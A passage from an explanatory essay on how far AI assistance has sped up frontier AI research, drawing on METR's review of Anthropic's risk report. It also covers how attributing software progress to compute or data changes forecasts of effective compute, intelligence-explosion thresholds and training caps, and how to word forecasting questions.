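The other standard formulas METR tried all gave results above 2. But if only half the new code is useful, useful code has increased fourfold and the result falls to 2. If coding had taken up 30% of researchers' time instead of half, an eightfold increase would give about 1.9. The calculation leaves out any help with tasks other than coding, and including it would raise the result.

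With an input of 2.8 and no extra compute for experiments, Greenblatt's formula gives software progress about 1.8 times as fast. So AI assistance could plausibly have caused much of the acceleration. But this estimate combines two uncertain conversions, and a plausible effect size doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

The share of research that AI does is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing that share, along with figures on the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. If people used the time this saved to do more of everything, research output would be 1/0.75 times as large, an increase of a third.

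That calculation probably misses most of the effect, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The compute figures could be more useful for attribution. If they separated experiments from final training runs over several years, outsiders could check whether R&D compute grew as Tadepalli expects.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is AI helping it make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

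METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

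Anthropic gave further estimates in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Mowshowitz cites the figures for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

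METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer, unreleased models. The differences between the other rows are too small to show a trend. METR's interval extends well above and below 2, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, and the test scores cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

The estimates also do not independently confirm one another, since they all rely on Anthropic's data and several probably use many of the same scores. Estimates from other companies would help more. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but this target does not measure how much AI is speeding up its research now.

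ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

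The redactions affect the 80% figure most because they remove most of the reasoning behind AI's share, whereas outsiders can at least compare the doubling with the scores of public models. The redacted evidence made METR more confident that progress had doubled, but METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. A reader who trusts METR has good reason to think that AI caused a substantial part of the acceleration, but much less reason to prefer 80% to 50%.

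In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a survey of how employees used the company's models provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of the survey. METR could make these criticisms because it could examine the survey, whereas outside researchers cannot examine most of the evidence behind the 80%.

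McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. According to Rodriguez, the company has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed its threshold. Anthropic based that statement on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models, so it is partly a forecast.

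## How does a wrong attribution distort a forecast?

To predict how capable AI models will be in a few years, forecasters often start by projecting effective compute, multiplying the expected growth in training compute by the expected growth in software efficiency. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses investment and hardware prices to estimate the physical FLOP available each year, then adjusts the total for algorithmic progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for the funder Open Philanthropy used similar inputs, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

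The estimate of software progress can move a forecast by years. Cotra's original median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

The figure for software progress is usually a residual, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It is the part of the rise in capability that extra compute doesn't explain, so we can't use it to tell whether software would have improved as much if compute had grown more slowly.

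Many forecasts assume that software efficiency would keep growing even if training runs stopped getting larger. In *GATE*, for example, the growth of software efficiency depends on research spending and the efficiency already reached, but not on the size of training runs.

### If compute grows more slowly

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and measured software progress is threefold. Suppose also that two thirds of the software progress, on a logarithmic scale, happens only because compute is growing. For example, some procedures may save more compute in larger runs, and larger budgets for experiments may lead to more discoveries. The factor of 3 is then the product of 3^(2/3), or about 2.08, which depends on compute growth, and 3^(1/3), or about 1.44, which doesn't.

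If compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the first part rises and falls with the logarithm of g, then

software growth = 3^(1/3) · 3^((2/3) · ln g / ln 4) ≈ 1.44 · g^0.53

| Compute growth per year | Software growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Forecast that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 | 35 | 24 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 1 (no growth) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3 |

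The wrong attribution doesn't distort the forecast while compute keeps growing fourfold a year, so accurate forecasts during those years are no evidence that the forecaster has the causes right. If growth then falls to twofold a year, the forecaster expects effective compute to rise about 7,800-fold in five years, but it rises only about 1,250-fold and takes 6.3 years to reach the expected level. If compute stops growing, the gain the forecaster expects in five years takes fifteen years.

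The two-thirds share is an assumption, but a calculation by Forethought gives rough support for a similar share. Using totals from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the progress therefore depended on growing compute. Most of the other half came from the Transformer, so a forecaster who doesn't expect another discovery of that size should assume slower progress at fixed compute.

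Growth could also conceivably slow to twofold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the past year. Training compute can grow at a different rate, though, because developers can change how much of their capacity they use for training.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make software even more dependent on compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on the compute that researchers use for experiments, not on the number of researchers. After an adjustment period,

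growth of software efficiency = (λ/β) · growth of experimental compute

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, with both rates on a logarithmic scale.

They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The size of the delay is more useful than the dates, which are probably out of date because they extend the trend of 2019 to 2025 and progress, at least at Anthropic, has sped up since then.

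When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth lowered the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But they did not establish that compute causes software progress. They checked that time horizons rise steadily with training compute within two families of models, which would also be true if software improved independently of compute. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily over the period they studied, so the past trend fits either explanation.

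### If better data runs out

A forecaster can make a similar mistake with data. Suppose that filtering a fixed stock of web pages accounts for half of the threefold yearly software progress on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. Over five years, a simple projection gives a 16-fold gain from filtering alone.

But a filter can't keep improving the same pages forever. Suppose even a perfect filter would save only nine times as much compute as today's. In *GATE*, growth in software as a whole slows in proportion to the remaining room for improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. If filtering follows the same rule, five years of it gives a gain of 4.8 instead of 16.

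Filtering may also help less as training runs grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper that Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, a forecaster who extrapolates from small models would overestimate the gain from filtering even before filtering reached its limit.

Generated data may not run out in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-time boost, while developers may be able to keep expanding the supply of post-training data. AI systems could help by designing new reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. A forecast that applies one limit to all data gains could therefore be too low. But generated data is also limited, because someone has to check the answers and models need compute to produce them.

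### Could software progress speed up on fixed hardware?

The attribution matters most for what forecasters call a software intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps speeding up without more hardware.

Ho describes the usual test, which is whether the return to research, r, is above 1. Doubling the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Suppose more efficient software lets the same chips do proportionally more research. If r is 2, the next doubling of efficiency needs only 1.4 times as much total effort, while the AI workforce has doubled, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much total effort, and progress slows down.

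A higher measured rate of software progress raises r, because the same past research effort then appears to have achieved more. Ho points out that some estimates of r assume threefold progress a year, while he now thinks the rate is closer to tenfold. By itself, the higher rate would make an explosion more likely.

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation can illustrate how much difference this makes. They ask how much researchers' productivity must rise with each point AI models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index to sustain an acceleration without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They estimate that multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, raises the index by 6.5 points. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or roughly 15% more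 research productivity per point.

In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, compounded. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing.

If software progress is tenfold a year and nothing else changes, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort also grew tenfold a year, the return would be 1 again and the threshold 15%.

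Scale-dependent improvements raise the threshold. If two thirds of the tenfold progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from growing compute, the return to research would be only 0.7, and researchers would need to become about 22% more productive per point. Ho objects that existing models of an explosion attribute gains from larger training runs to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues show how severe this bottleneck could be with two formulas, where A is the quality of the available procedures and T is training compute:

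capability = A · T

capability = min(A, T) · T

If A and T are both 100, each formula gives 10,000. Suppose automated researchers then raise A to 10,000 while T stays at 100. The first formula now gives 1,000,000, but the second still gives 10,000 because it assumes the new procedures don't help without larger training runs. The second formula is deliberately extreme, and real procedures probably fall between the two.

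They also suggest why the past may exaggerate the bottleneck. Researchers may have found so many procedures that work best at large scale because compute was growing, and they had little reason to look for such procedures before they could use them. With fixed hardware, they would look for improvements that work on it. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such improvements exist. Ho suspects that large ones are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, though he accepts that far more capable AI researchers might succeed.

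Ho also notes that the bottleneck may matter less for data. Better reinforcement learning environments might be enough to drive an explosion, unless their benefits also depend on scale. He considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the evidence, but still gives about a 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year.

Compute for experiments could be a separate bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the sceptics' argument that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, so beyond some point, more AI researchers would only wait for chips. It replies that thinking can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. For example, AI researchers might choose better experiments or stop bad ones sooner. Forethought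 concludes that there is a good chance compute would not slow an explosion until its late stages. This reply does not address the bottleneck in training compute.

In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought adds that the history can support either a lower or a higher forecast. If much of past progress needed growing compute, we should expect less progress with compute fixed. But larger training runs may also make new kinds of improvement possible, so the past is a poor guide to what researchers could find later. Many more improvements might be available in an explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP than in one that began at 10²⁷.

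The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters note that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would have 59,000 times as much effective compute after ten years, compared with only 39 times as much at 1.44-fold a year. If progress depends heavily on scale, the cap would remain effective much longer than its drafters expect, and there would be less need to restrict research as well.

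### How to word a forecasting question

Forecasters can test their views on software progress by predicting it only if people can agree afterwards on what happened. *How can we forecast algorithmic progress*, a post on the forecasting site Metaculus, introduced a set of questions that shows how much wording matters. One was how few frames (game images) a program would need by 2020 to match the Atari performance of a basic DQN, an early game-playing network. That question has a reference procedure, a yardstick and a date, but it measures savings in data, so a program could do well by using far more compute on each frame.

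Another question in the set was whether the growth rate of "conceptual AI insights" would remain linear in 2019. The answer depends on what counts as an insight, and two careful judges could easily disagree about that.

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated the chance that effective compute would grow more in some two-year period before 2029 than it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert's estimate was 20% and the median superforecaster's was 8%.

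METR defined the growth between two models as the factor by which compute would have had to increase to match the newer model using the algorithms available at the time of the older model. This definition fixes the reference procedure and includes gains from both compute and software. But it depends on a training run that nobody is likely to attempt, so someone would have to estimate the factor. If the improvements depend on scale, two reasonable estimates could differ enough to change the conclusion about whether the threefold acceleration had happened.

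Forecasters can also lose information by predicting each input separately. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares tournament forecasts with the model's assumptions about investment and algorithmic progress. Even if both forecasts are reasonable on their own, multiplying them can give a wrong answer if one depends on the other. Organisers could instead ask for two forecasts of software progress, one assuming training compute doubles in the following year and one assuming it quadruples. If the two answers are the same, the forecaster believes software progress doesn't depend on compute growth.

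For a single new procedure, a question could ask: "By 31 December 2027, will anyone publish a training procedure that matches OLMo 2's recipe with half the compute?" That is still too loose, but these conditions would make it possible to settle:

| Condition | Wording | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Reference procedure | OLMo 2's published recipe, with both procedures given the same number of tuning trials | Comparing a tuned procedure with an untuned one |
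| Compute | 10²¹ FLOP for the old procedure and at most 5 × 10²⁰ for the new one | Choosing the scale after seeing the results |
| Data | The same corpus and tokenizer, with no teacher model | Crediting the procedure with better text or distillation |
| Yardstick | Average loss on a named held-out text | Choosing the most flattering test |
| Replication | Another group confirms the result by 30 June 2028, with three new seeds for each procedure | Mistaking a lucky run for a gain |

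The organisers should also specify how the question will be resolved if nobody attempts the replication. They could count that as a "no", but forecasters would then be predicting other researchers' interest as well as the procedure's quality. Paying for the replication in advance would avoid this. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, one run of 10²¹ FLOP takes about 700 chip-hours, so many laboratories could afford the final runs, though tuning would add to the cost.

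Organisers could also ask the same question at 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the new procedure halved the compute needed at the larger scale but saved none at the smaller one, forecasters would have direct evidence that its benefit depends on scale. They would then have a reason to expect less from it if compute stopped growing.
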